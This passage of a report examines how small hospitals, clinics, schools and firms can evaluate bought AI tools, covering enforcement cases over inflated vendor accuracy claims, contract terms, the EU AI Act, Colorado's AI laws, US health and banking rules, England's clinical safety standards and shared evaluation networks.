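| Pieces Technologies | Fewer than one severe invented statement per 100,000 | The figure was probably inaccurate | Clearer information about risks and measures |
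| Evolv | Scanners that detect all weapons and ignore harmless items | Scanners missed weapons and flagged laptops and water bottles | Some schools could cancel their contracts |
| Workado | 98% accuracy at telling AI text from human text | 53% on general text | An email about the order |
| accessiBe | Any website made to meet accessibility guidelines | Some websites still failed | Possible refunds from a $1 million payment |

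Pieces sells software that summarises hospital patients' records. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used it and that the company had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. At the company's claimed rate, no more than about 54 of those would have contained a severe hallucination, or invented statement. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General's Office found that the company's metrics were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals, though its announcement gave no corrected rate. Pieces denied this and any wrongdoing, arguing that the industry had no agreed way to classify hallucinations by risk. That is a fair point, but it is also a reason to be cautious about advertising a rate.

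The settlement imposed no financial penalty. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, Pieces had to disclose clearly what its measures meant or have an outside auditor substantiate them. A small hospital would learn more from the audit, since it lacks the staff to judge a technical explanation, but the agreement left the choice to Pieces. The agreement runs for five years, and Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that the attorney general could rescind it after one year on request.

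Buyers of Evolv's scanners had more at stake. The scanners screened people entering more than 800 schools in 40 states, and schools made up half of the company's business. The FTC alleged that Evolv had claimed to detect all weapons while letting pupils keep harmless items in their bags. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a pupil. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate was then reportedly 50%. Hospitals face the same trade-off between missed cases and false alarms when they choose a sepsis cut-off. Evolv later recommended extra staff and conveyor belts for sorting harmless items, which made the system more like the cheaper metal detectors it was meant to replace.

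The schools' contracts ran for several years and gave them no right to cancel. The settlement of November 2024 gave some of them that right, but only for contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Evolv (2025) explains that the settlement excluded any school or district that had tried the scanners for at least 30 days before buying, bought 15 or more, or added more over 45 days after first using them. Those buyers presumably had a better chance to judge the product. The right to cancel therefore went mainly to small customers that had bought without a long trial.

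Of the 65 eligible customers, five cancelled, giving up 24 of the 237 scanners involved. Evolv presents this as proof of satisfaction, and four customers bought more. But some of the 60 that stayed may have lacked a replacement or the money for one. Even the five that cancelled asked to keep their scanners until the end of the school year. They owed no further fees, but the settlement did not refund what they had already paid.

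The limits of the FTC's legal power partly explain this. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2024) supported the case but argued that the agency could not create a cancellation right under the section of the law it had used. She cited a 2021 Supreme Court decision that the same section does not let the FTC recover customers' money. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson thought the right was lawful because it stopped Evolv from enforcing contracts it had won through misrepresentation. Under either view, a school may not be able to rely on a regulator to get its money back.

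Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged in April 2025 that independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general-purpose writing, because the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic text. A business checking its web articles was therefore using the tool on writing it handled badly. A buyer could not tell from the advertised figure which kind of writing it referred to, but could have discovered the problem by submitting a few dozen texts of known origin. The FTC's final order requires Workado to have evidence for future claims and to email eligible customers, but lists no refunds.

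accessiBe's customers were buying compliance with rules that many of them did not understand. Its software was supposed to make websites usable by people with disabilities. Fredrikson, a law firm, quotes an advertisement that promised compliance within 48 hours for $490 a year. The FTC alleged that the software failed on some sites and that the company had disguised paid articles as independent reviews, so a buyer who looked for a second opinion might have found the vendor's own. The company agreed to pay $1 million, which the FTC may use for refunds. That would cover one year's fee for about 2,000 customers at the advertised price.

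Scores of accessiBe's customers have also faced lawsuits over their websites, according to Fredrikson. accessiBe replies that no customer has lost a court case because its software failed to support accessibility. This reply leaves out the cost of defending or settling a case, which can be many times $490.

Officials with the power and time to investigate began all four cases. The cases improved what the companies must disclose in future, but most buyers recovered little or nothing. The federal settlements over false EHR certification were far larger because the government had paid for the software.

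### What the vendor can see

Vendors have a reasonable case for refusing to guarantee results at every site. The ONC guide of 2016 accepts that neither side should carry complete responsibility, because performance depends on the product, how the customer installs it and how staff use it. The tests of drug warnings support this, because hospitals with the same database got very different scores. A vendor that guaranteed results would be liable for settings its customers chose. Unlimited liability would also raise the price or deter some companies from selling to small clinics.

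Evolv could make a similar argument, since school officials had changed the sensitivity of its scanners. The company says it consistently encouraged customers to test the technology independently. SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* includes Evolv's statement that the FTC challenged the company's past marketing but not the core effectiveness of its product. Advice to test is useful to a large district, but a small one may have bought the scanners because it believed the advertising.

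The argument that a vendor cannot see local use is weaker for AI than it was for Wilson's laboratory software. A company that runs an AI scribe on its own servers handles the recording, the draft and often the final note. It can compare error rates across thousands of clinics and spot a sudden change the day after an update, which no single customer can do. Cerner had the same advantage with the lost orders at Spokane. Privacy rules and contracts may limit what a vendor can do with patients' records, so the parties would have to agree to this monitoring, but a vendor that has such an agreement can no longer claim that it cannot see local use.

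A scribe vendor controls the default settings, the clarity of its warnings, the timing of updates and how quickly it tells other customers about a fault that one of them has reported. Making it responsible for these would not require it to guarantee anything that happens on the ward. It cannot make a tired doctor read a note, and it should not pay when a clinic uses the product for something the contract forbids.

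### Terms a small buyer can get

The law firms assume that the buyer can bargain. ONC's 2016 guide also covers "take it or leave it" contracts. It lists four things that affect a buyer's chances of negotiating: how much the vendor values its business, the size of the practice, how much it is spending and the vendor's market share. A two-doctor practice does badly on the first three, and also on the last if it wants the product that comes with its EHR. Even the Regional Extension Centers often got no response from vendors.

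None of the law firms reports how often vendors agree to the terms it recommends, so the chances of agreement in the table below are estimates based on what each concession would cost the vendor.

| Subject | What lawyers advise asking for | What a small buyer might get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Warranty on specific measures | The vendor's own published figures, attached to the contract |
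| Liability | A higher cap for patient harm | Probably nothing beyond the standard cap |
| Indemnity | Cover for harmful outputs | Written confirmation that ordinary configuration does not void existing cover |
| Insurance | Minimum cover, with the buyer named on the policy | A certificate of insurance |
| Model changes | Approval in advance | An email before or soon after each change |
| Performance data | Audit rights | A standard report on the buyer's own site |
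| Renewal | Time to reconsider the terms | A short first term, or a reminder before renewal |

The most promising of these requests is to attach the advertised figures to the contract, because the vendor has already made the claim in public. ONC's guide suggests adding the specifications or marketing material as an exhibit and stating that the exhibit is part of the contract. A refusal may mean that the vendor doubts the figures. The attachment should include the test conditions, since Workado's 98% and Epic's original sepsis figures meant little without them.

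The guide also advises having a "Plan B", such as staying with the current system for another year or talking to a second vendor. A fallback is easier to arrange for an AI scribe, which a clinic can replace in weeks, than for a sepsis alert built into the EHR. A practice may also have no contract of its own to negotiate. Large health systems sometimes subsidise EHRs for smaller practices nearby, and ONC warns that a practice that accepts will usually lose some say over the vendor and the terms. The arrangement can still be worthwhile, because the practice may get technical help from the larger organisation.

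A small buyer should look hardest at the terms for leaving the contract, because they determine whether it can act on anything else it learns. ONC describes a rural primary care practice that refused to pay its EHR vendor's maintenance fees. The vendor used disabling technology to lock the practice out, and the doctors could no longer look up the medical histories of their 4,000 patients. A clinic that stops using an AI scribe loses some convenience, but if the vendor holds the only copy of the notes, the clinic needs a written right to export them before any dispute begins.

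## What the law asks of a deployer

A contract gives a small buyer only what the vendor will concede, but a law can give every buyer the same terms, as the federal ban on gag clauses did for customers of certified electronic health records. Laws also place duties on the buyer. A school needs no statistics to tell parents that software helped place their child, but it cannot show that the software treats boys and girls alike unless somebody tests it. The rules below differ most in how much of that testing they leave to the deployer.

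| Rule | Main duties of the deployer | Testing skill needed | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Follow the vendor's instructions, supervise, monitor, report | Little, if the instructions are sensible | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Colorado's 2024 law | Take reasonable care against discrimination, assess the system every year | Much, except for small deployers | Replaced, never enforced |
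| Colorado's 2026 law | Give notices, offer human review | None | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| US anti-discrimination rule for health care | Make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination | Some, depending on size | In force |
| England's DCB0160 | Assess clinical risks, keep a log of hazards | Clinical judgement more than statistics | In force |
| US guidance on banks' models | Validate the bank's own use of a bought model | Some, in proportion to risk | Advisory |

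### Europe's list of duties

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets into a school. Others are high-risk because they are, or are part of, products that already need outside approval under EU safety law, including many medical devices. If the invented hospital were in Europe, its sepsis alert would probably be high-risk as a medical device. The small firm's tool for ranking applicants is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. An AI scribe that only drafts notes would probably fall into neither category. The school's essay detector is harder to classify, because the list covers software that looks for cheating "during tests", and a homework essay may not be a test.

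Under the Act, the company that makes or sells the system is the "provider". Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties, and the European Commission's *Article 26* gives the official text. The table omits a paragraph on police use of biometric identification.

| Duty | What the deployer needs | What it needs from the vendor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use the system according to its instructions | Somebody who reads them | Clear instructions |
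| Assign people to oversee it who have the competence, training, authority and support | Staff time | An account of typical errors |
| Ensure that input data are relevant and representative, where the deployer controls them | Knowledge of its own patients or customers | The population the system is meant for |
| Monitor the system on the basis of the instructions | A record of what it does | A statement of what to watch |
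| Suspend use and report if the system may present a risk; report serious incidents at once | Authority to switch it off | A contact who answers |
| Keep automatic logs for at least six months, where the deployer controls them | Storage | A way to export them |
| Tell workers before using it on them | A notice | Nothing |
| Tell people when a system on the list of uses helps to decide about them | A notice | Nothing |
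| Public bodies only: register, and avoid systems missing from the EU database | An online check | Registration by the vendor |
| Use the vendor's information in any data protection assessment | Somebody who knows privacy law | The information |
| Cooperate with the authorities | Records | Nothing |

Article 26 does not itself require a deployer to measure the system's accuracy, but the vendor's instructions may, and they determine what the deployer's monitoring duty involves. If the instructions for a sepsis alert tell the hospital to count alerts each month and call the vendor when nurses dismiss more than 95% of them, a ward manager can do that. If they tell the hospital to measure sensitivity on its own patients every year, a hospital with 20 sepsis cases a year will get an estimate too imprecise to be of much use. Article 26 has no exception for instructions that a small deployer cannot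 follow, and a vendor worried about lawsuits has some reason to write demanding ones. A buyer should therefore read the instructions before signing, because the Act makes following them part of its legal obligations.

The duty to suspend use is easier for a small site to meet than it looks, because the deployer needs only "reason to consider" that the system may present a risk when people use it as instructed. A nurse's report that the alert missed two obvious cases could be enough, and the hospital would not have to prove that the model was at fault. It must then tell the vendor or distributor and the national authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must tell the vendor immediately, and then the distributor and the authority. A deployer that keeps poor records will rarely have reason to consider that there is a risk, so this duty may be lighter for careless hospitals.

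Some deployers must also write a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system for one of the listed uses. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* explains that this applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The assessment covers how and how often the deployer will use the system, whom it will affect, the risks to those people, the human oversight, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. A head teacher could write most of this without seeing a test result, but the section on risks would be weak, because a school that has never tested an admissions tool can only repeat what the vendor has disclosed about its errors.

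### The European delay and the relief for small firms

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them. The National Law Review reports that systems for listed uses, including employment and education, now have until 2 December 2027. Future of Life Institute's *Article 26* gives 2 August 2028 for systems that fall under product safety law. The firm with the applicant ranker therefore has about a year to prepare, and the hospital with the sepsis alert has about 20 months. For private deployers, the Act also exempts most systems already on the market before those dates, unless their design later changes significantly.

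The preamble to the European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. Vendors need the standards to show that a product complies, so this is a fair reason to postpone their duties. The case for postponing deployers' duties is weaker, since a hospital can appoint a supervisor or keep its logs without a technical standard. But a deployer can hardly follow instructions that its vendor has not yet had to write, so lawmakers would have had trouble postponing only the vendors' duties.

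Small firms are not exempt from Article 26, but the Act lowers their maximum fines. For a breach of the deployer's duties, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. A firm with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks at most €60,000. The amendment extends several of the Act's concessions to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise. It also simplifies documentation, which mostly helps small companies that make AI.

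Many of the organisations that most need relief do not qualify for any. The amendment uses the definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise from a 2003 recommendation, which generally excludes any enterprise in which public bodies hold 25% or more of the capital or votes. A municipal hospital with 25 beds or a state school with 12 teachers therefore does not count as a small enterprise.

Another change applies to every deployer, including a clinic whose scribe is not high-risk. The original Act required deployers to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy", or understanding of the systems they use. The amendment requires only that deployers take measures to support AI literacy, because the stricter duty was a heavy burden on smaller enterprises. A clinic can meet the new requirement by showing its doctors examples of the scribe's mistakes, which is worth doing even if the law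 doesn't require it.

The amendment also allows, but does not require, deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. European privacy law had made such checks legally risky. The change will mostly benefit deployers with enough cases to split into groups.

Article 25 is the part of the Act most likely to catch a small firm out. A deployer that changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. For example, a firm with 30 employees might paste applicants' CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and ask it to rank them. Because the chatbot was not offered for hiring, the firm may then have to run a risk-management system, write technical documentation and test for accuracy and bias. It could not do any of this, and it probably would not know that it had to. Its duties would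 be far lighter if it bought a product made for hiring, so that is the safer choice for a small employer, even though the chatbot is cheaper and may rank the CVs just as well.

### Colorado's first law

In 2024 Colorado passed SB 24-205, the first broad AI law in the United States. It took the opposite approach to the EU's by making deployers responsible for finding out whether their systems discriminated. The law covered AI that played a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, schooling, loans, housing and health care. Both developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful unequal treatment or impact caused by an AI system.

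A deployer had to run a risk-management programme. It also had to complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial change to the system. The assessment had to analyse the risk of discrimination and describe the system's known limits, the metrics the deployer used to judge its performance and the plan for monitoring it. The deployer had to review each system yearly for discrimination and tell the state attorney general if it found any.

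A deployer cannot do that yearly review properly without testing, and a small one may not manage it even with a good analyst. Suppose a firm's software screens 100 men and 100 women in a year and passes 30 of the men and 20 of the women. Women pass at two-thirds of the men's rate, well below the four-fifths that American regulators and courts have long used as a rule of thumb for suspecting discrimination. To see how much of the gap could be chance, an analyst calculates the standard error of the difference:

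√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 100 + 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.06

The gap is 10 percentage points against women, with a 95% range from about 2 points in their favour to about 22 points against them. The firm would have good reason to worry but could not tell whether the software was at fault.

The legislature had anticipated part of this problem. A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time employees did not have to run the programme or write the assessment if it used the system as the developer intended, did not train it on its own data, and published any assessment the developer had supplied. This moved the testing to the developer, which was best able to do it. Exempt deployers still had the general duty of care and the duty to notify the attorney general.

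A two-doctor practice was under the 50-employee limit, but the limit also excluded most 25-bed hospitals and many school districts with no data analyst. Under the condition about training data, a small site that tuned a model on its own cases, as experts on sepsis alerts recommend, would have lost the exemption. Hospitals had a separate exemption for AI recommendations that a clinician had to act on, but only if the recommendation did not count as high-risk.

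No deployer ever had to comply. The legislature moved the starting date from February to 30 June 2026, and industry continued to object. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April while a lawsuit was pending. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* adds that the attorney general had confirmed he would not enforce the law over the summer. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May. Robert Rodriguez, the senator who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that the original was "pretty aggressive" and that he had perhaps been "a little bit ahead" of his time. Since the law never took effect, nobody knows whether small deployers would have produced useful assessments or bought standard ones from consultants.

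### Colorado's replacement

The new law, SB 26-189, covers "automated decision-making technology", which the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) describes as technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a prediction, ranking or score. The law drops the impact assessments and many of the other procedural duties in the Colorado AI Act, which it replaces (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

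Developers must now give deployers documentation about the AI system. Deployers must tell people when they use it in an important decision, and offer human review. None of this requires the skill to test the system, but the reviewer must be able to reach a different decision. If a firm's software rejects an applicant, a manager can review the rejection by reading the CV and deciding afresh, but not by just looking up the score again.

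The law also divides liability between the developer and the deployer according to their relative fault. Suppose a court awards $100,000 to an applicant whom a ranking tool unlawfully rejected. The court finds the vendor 70% at fault, because the vendor knew that the tool marked down people with career breaks and left this out of its documentation. The employer would owe $30,000. Under an indemnity like those EHR vendors once demanded, the employer could have had to pay the vendor's $70,000 as well. The new law voids some of these indemnities, which protects small firms without their having to negotiate.

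The drawback of the simpler design is that nobody in Colorado has to check whether the tool discriminates at a particular workplace. Ordinary discrimination law still applies to the employer, so a firm can be liable for bias it had no duty to look for. It would find out from a complaint, and by then the tool might have ranked hundreds of people. The documentation helps only if the vendor has tested for that kind of bias and reports the results.

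The law will do little for the invented hospital, because it exempts most health care providers. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* gives its starting date as 1 January 2027. A court could still intervene, since the objections that stopped the earlier law came partly from a federal government opposed to state regulation of AI. But the new law drops the duty critics disliked most, which was to prevent discrimination.

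### Federal health rules in the United States

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars hospitals and clinics that take federal money, including nearly all that treat Medicare or Medicaid patients, from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added a rule about "patient care decision support tools", which include both sepsis alerts and paper charts for estimating kidney function. Since May 2025 providers have had to make "reasonable efforts" to identify tools that use any of those traits as an input, and then to reduce the risk that using these tools leads to discrimination.

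This part of the rule is still in force. In October 2025, a federal court struck down provisions on gender identity in a case brought by Tennessee and other states. HHS (2026) confirmed in a June 2026 notice that it could not enforce those provisions and that the rest of the rule remained in force.

How much testing counts as reasonable depends on the provider. When HHS published the rule, it said it would consider the provider's size and resources, so a large hospital with an IT department should do more than a small practice. It would also consider whether the provider used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer had told the provider, and whether the provider had a process for evaluating tools, which could include asking the vendor and reading the medical literature. *New federal rules on nondiscrimination in health care*, an ADA News article that the American Dental Association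 wrote for its members, says the duty covers predictive analytics and other AI, and promises further guidance on compliance.

The 25-bed hospital should be able to find out with one email to the vendor whether the sepsis alert uses age or sex. Deciding what to do about the answer is harder. The alert's many false alarms among older patients at Tufts may not be discrimination, because older people are at higher risk. The hospital can also warn its nurses about these false alarms. It would be worse if the alert missed more cases in one racial group than in another. With 20 cases a year, the hospital could never detect this itself, so its reasonable effort would be to ask the vendor for results by race and keep the reply.

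Until 28 December, the federal disclosure duty on certified EHRs also gives the hospital some of that information without the hospital having to ask. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a professional society for health IT, shows how closely the disclosures matched the anti-discrimination rule. The older requirement covered only a tool's bibliographic citation, developer, funder and release dates. The 2024 version added, among other things, whether the tool used particular demographic data, and required the information to be in plain language that users could reach from the screen.

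Once the disclosures end, the hospital will still have to make a reasonable effort to learn whether its alert uses age or race, but certification rules will no longer require the vendor to tell it. The hospital can still ask, and a refusal might help show that it made that effort.

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to record the alerts that staff override, the outputs they reverse and the time each review takes. A small site can do this for an alert that fires twice a week. The record would not prove that the tool treats everyone equally, but it would help a hospital that had to explain itself to an investigator.

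Medical device rules require little of buyers beyond reporting, and they require nothing of the smallest buyers, because the FDA does not count doctors' offices among the facilities that must report. This saves a two-doctor practice some paperwork, but the FDA loses reports from the places where a tool is least likely to have been tested.

### England's paired standards

In England, the safety standard DCB0129 applies to companies that make health IT systems, and a matching standard, DCB0160, applies to the organisations that use them. NHS England treats both as mandatory for the health service, and in its 2025 guidance on AI scribes it tells organisations to comply with them before use.

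Under DCB0129, the company must look for ways its product could harm a patient, record them in a hazard log, reduce the risks and write up its reasoning in a safety case report, which goes to the customer. Under DCB0160, the hospital or practice does the same for its own installation, starting from the company's documents. It must have a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management, who reviews and approves the work. It must also reassess the risks when the product or how staff use it changes.

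Most of this work involves thinking through what could go wrong, so it suits people who know the clinic but not statistics. For example, before a practice starts using an AI scribe, a doctor, a nurse and the practice manager ask how it could hurt someone. It might leave a drug allergy out of a note. They rate the harm as major and the likelihood as low, because the doctor reads every draft, and combine the two ratings on a grid that shows whether the risk is acceptable. They add a control requiring staff to take allergies from the patient's record, never from the scribe's note, and record in the log who is responsible for it.

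Rating likelihood is the weak step. The group can see how an omission would cause harm, but they are guessing at how often omissions happen and how often the doctor would miss them. A small practice could improve its guess with the vendor's hazard log, published error rates like those from Davis, or a check of 60 of its own notes. The guess would be worse for a sepsis alert, because a missed case leaves no obvious trace. The group therefore still needs testing, but they can use the standard to identify which result they are missing.

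Many organisations have not done the work. In a 2025 national study in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, based on freedom-of-information requests to NHS organisations in England, most of the digital products that the organisations reported using did not have full assurance under both standards. Missing paperwork does not necessarily make a product dangerous, and some staff may have thought carefully about the risks without writing anything down. But the standards had been mandatory for years, and NHS organisations have more central support than an independent American hospital. Even a duty that needs no statistical skill can evidently go undone if nobody has time for it or checks that it has been done.

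### Small banks and bought models

Banks have used bought models, for instance to score loan applicants, for longer than hospitals have. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the risks of models. The guidance is advisory, but examiners use it when they inspect a bank.

Under the guidance, a bank should hold a model it bought to the same principles as one it built. The bank should get evidence from the vendor about the model's design, intended use, test results and limits. It should expect the vendor to monitor the model and share the results. It should document and justify any settings it changes, compare the model's predictions with what happened to its own customers, and have a plan in case the vendor stops supporting the product. These duties go further than a deployer's duties under Article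 26, because the bank must validate its own use of the model.

The guidance allows for the possibility that the bank may never see the vendor's code, and suggests other checks. In sensitivity analysis, the bank changes one input at a time and checks whether the output changes sensibly. A loan officer could enter the same invented applicant with a debt of $5,000 and then $50,000, and ask the vendor for an explanation if the score improves with the larger debt. In benchmarking, the bank compares the model's answers with those of another model or an experienced employee. A small bank can do both, but comparing predictions with outcomes is harder because defaults are rare. If the bank makes 500 loans a year and 2% default, it has 10 defaults to learn from, half as many as the hospital has sepsis cases.

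Supervisors have increasingly taken this into account. When the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises many smaller banks, adopted the guidance in 2017, it did not expect it to apply to most banks with assets under $1 billion. In October 2025 the OCC clarified that community banks, which it defines as those with assets up to $30 billion, do not have to validate their models every year. A bank may decide how often and how thoroughly to validate according to its risks, and examiners will not criticise it solely for that decision if it is reasonable.

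The bank supervisors reduced the amount of testing but still expected a deployer to understand how it uses a model. They could do this safely because examiners visit small banks regularly and can tell a reasonable choice from a careless one. A clinic with an AI scribe has no such examiner. The EU's AI Act relies on the same supervision when it treats a bank as having met its monitoring duty if the bank follows the internal governance rules of financial services law.

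### Paying for harm in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive does not require deployers to test AI systems, but it affects who pays when an untested system injures someone. EU countries must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if they were not at fault, and it counts software as a product, including AI that runs on the vendor's own servers.

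Suppose a patient in a small French clinic has a severe allergic reaction because the AI scribe left an allergy out of the note. The patient can claim against the vendor without showing that the vendor was careless. The patient must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but a court can order the vendor to disclose evidence. The court can also presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that the defect or link is likely. Contract terms cannot limit this liability, so a cap of 12 months' fees would not bind the patient. The vendor also remains liable for defects that its later updates introduce.

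A deployer can become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control. A hospital should be safe from this liability if it moves a cut-off within the range the vendor allows, but it may not be if it retrains the model without the vendor's involvement, so it should ask before doing that.

The directive leaves the deployer's liability to national law. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a companion proposal that would have made it easier to sue vendors and deployers for negligence with AI. The directive compensates only individuals, so it does not cover a clinic's lost income or legal fees. If the patient sues the clinic instead of the vendor, the clinic may have to recover what it pays through its contract with the vendor, and the cap would then apply.

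## Who else can do the checking

A hospital that sees 20 sepsis cases a year can keep logs and appoint a supervisor, as the law may require, but it cannot measure a model's accuracy on its own. Several other parties could do part of that work. They differ in who pays them, how many sites they reach and how much they have demonstrated so far.

| Who could check | Who pays | Reach | What it has reported |
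| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mentoring network | Charitable funders | Five organisations in 2024–25 | Three products piloted, staff more confident |
| Shared IT provider | Member clinics, federal grants | Hundreds of clinics | Its methods, and accounts of single customers |
| Parent hospital system | The parent | More than two-thirds of US hospitals | Tests of some models at some sites |
| Vendor | The customer, through the price | Every customer | Its own figures |
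| Laboratory or accreditor | Hospitals or vendors | Whoever applies | Guidance, and a certificate for governance |
| AI that grades AI | Vendor or buyer | Anyone with access to the inputs | Early research |

### Mentors for five organisations

The Health AI Partnership, the Duke University network that helped North Country HealthCare prepare its scribe, uses what it calls a hub-and-spoke method, in which organisations that know AI (the hubs) advise organisations buying their first product (the spokes). Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Impact Report Volume 26* (2026) describes the first round, which ran from September 2024 to September 2025. Duke and ten other hubs, including health systems, an international law firm and an EHR vendor, helped four community health centres and one community hospital free of charge.

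*Bridging the AI Digital Divide in the Safety Net* (Balu and Hasan, 2025) lists what the sites were buying. Clinics in Flagstaff, Arizona, and Cleveland, Texas, wanted ambient scribes. One in Minneapolis chose Epic's model for predicting missed appointments, and one in San Diego chose software to screen for diabetic eye disease. The hospital, in Raleigh, North Carolina, chose Epic's second sepsis model. Each site got a project plan and a mentor. According to Fierce Healthcare, the sites could also put questions to Mayo Clinic and the law firm DLA Piper every month, which clinics of this size could not normally afford.

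By the end, three of the five had piloted their product and the other two expected to within months. Minneapolis was probably one of the two. Health AI Partnership's *Beyond the Hype*, an announcement for an online talk, explains that the clinic had to postpone its predictive tool and worked instead on how it would judge and track future ones. The speakers were two nurses who support the clinic's EHR, which suggests what kind of staff handle AI governance in such places.

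Duke also reports a 53% rise in the organisations' knowledge of AI, and that 89% of the teams rated their knowledge as medium or high. There were only five teams, so the 89% must be a share of individual people, perhaps as few as nine, who rated themselves. Duke's account gives no accuracy figure for any of the five products and doesn't mention any site finding a fault. Gulamali and colleagues, who include the network's organisers, wrote in 2025 that an independent evaluation was under way. They also argued that such programmes should show safe and effective use and not just adoption, which the pilot has not yet done much to show.

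The account gives more detail on what went wrong. The sites struggled to interpret vendors' data and had no method for judging a product during the pilot or after it. Mentors helped them choose measures and collect baseline figures, without which a clinic can't tell whether a scribe has changed anything. Every site still had money problems and little power to negotiate with vendors. A mentor can therefore do much of the work of reading evidence, designing a test and reviewing a contract, but the clinic still has to extract the data, train staff and report errors. Gulamali and colleagues would let a hub or a hired firm fill some places on the spoke's own AI team, so the invented hospital could borrow the analyst it lacks.

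Mentors can also pass on methods that need few staff. Balu and Hasan give the example of a silent trial, in which a model runs on live patients but nobody on the ward sees its alarms. Duke had trained a model on 17,491 past hospital visits to predict sepsis in children. On 6,545 later visits it had an area under the curve of 0.86, and the team expected about two alarms a day. In the two-month silent trial, the model raised 30 alarms a day, flagging almost every child in the emergency department within an hour of arrival. Duke attributed this to label leakage, meaning the training records held clues to the answer that a new patient's record does not yet contain. After the team retrained the model without the component that had picked up the clues, a measure of how reliable its alarms were fell from 0.48 to 0.01.

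A simple count of alarms exposed the fault that tests on past records had missed. The invented hospital's alert should flag about 114 patients a year, or nine or ten a month. If it flagged 140 in a month-long silent trial, in which nurses don't see the alerts, the IT manager could tell that something was wrong without a statistician. But the hospital can only run this trial if the vendor allows it.

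The network's main limit is its size, since the pilot reached fewer than one in a thousand of the country's community health centres and hospitals. Gulamali and colleagues want federal or state governments to pay for more hubs, as the federal government did with the Regional Extension Centers and later with 14 telehealth resource centres. They note that the share of physicians whose practices offered telehealth rose from 25% in 2018 to 74% in 2022. Most of that rise must be due to the pandemic and Medicare's decision to pay for remote visits, and the figure again measures adoption.

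No such public programme for AI exists yet, though Duke is exploring one with North Carolina's Office of Rural Health. Mark Sendak, who co-led the network, has left Duke to run Vega Health, a company that aims to bring AI built at Duke and elsewhere to community and rural hospitals. In its first eight months it raised $5 million, signed two health systems and completed one installation. A company may reach more hospitals than a grant would, but one that supplies AI as well as advice is a vendor, so its customers will need somebody else to check its products.

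### Clinics that share an IT department

Some clinics already get help from the organisation that runs their software. OCHIN, a non-profit, provides a shared electronic health record system to independent clinics that could not each support one. Stoll (2025) reports in *AI in Safety Net Facilities* that OCHIN serves more than 300 organisations in 44 states, with 40,000 clinicians and over 10.5 million patients. These organisations include a third of the country's federally qualified health centres, the main type of community health centre.

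Rare faults are easier to spot at that size. If a scribe put the wrong drug in one note in 10,000, the error would occur about once a year in a two-doctor practice and about 450 times a year among 1,000 OCHIN clinicians writing notes at the same rate. Somebody would still have to collect the cases, but OCHIN is well placed to do that because it runs the system that stores the notes.

Unlike a mentor, OCHIN hosts the EHR, so it can change a setting, try an update on a copy and confirm the result for many clinics at once. But one wrong setting could reach all of them at the same time. The clinics therefore still have to report what they see and say whether a setting that suits a large urban centre also suits them.

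The published evidence mostly describes methods. Stoll, OCHIN's head of external affairs, lists local validation, human oversight and continuous monitoring among the organisation's principles, but gives no error rates. OCHIN (2026) describes how it helped Signature Health, an Ohio health centre with about 30,000 patients, to adopt AI that reduces paperwork and after-hours work. Those are good reasons to buy a scribe, but the clinic could achieve both without knowing how often its notes are wrong.

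The US federal government already pays for some help of this kind through Health Center Controlled Networks, groups of health centres that share IT support. OCHIN (2025) reports that more than 50 of its staff work on its network, whose current grant runs from 2025 to 2028. In Massachusetts, the health centres' association, Mass League, runs a shared AI strategy under the same programme. Staff at Iowa's association told CHAI that their health centres did not know where to start with AI, and that the association lacked the capacity to follow every new rule and product. The association now shares CHAI's materials with its health centres.

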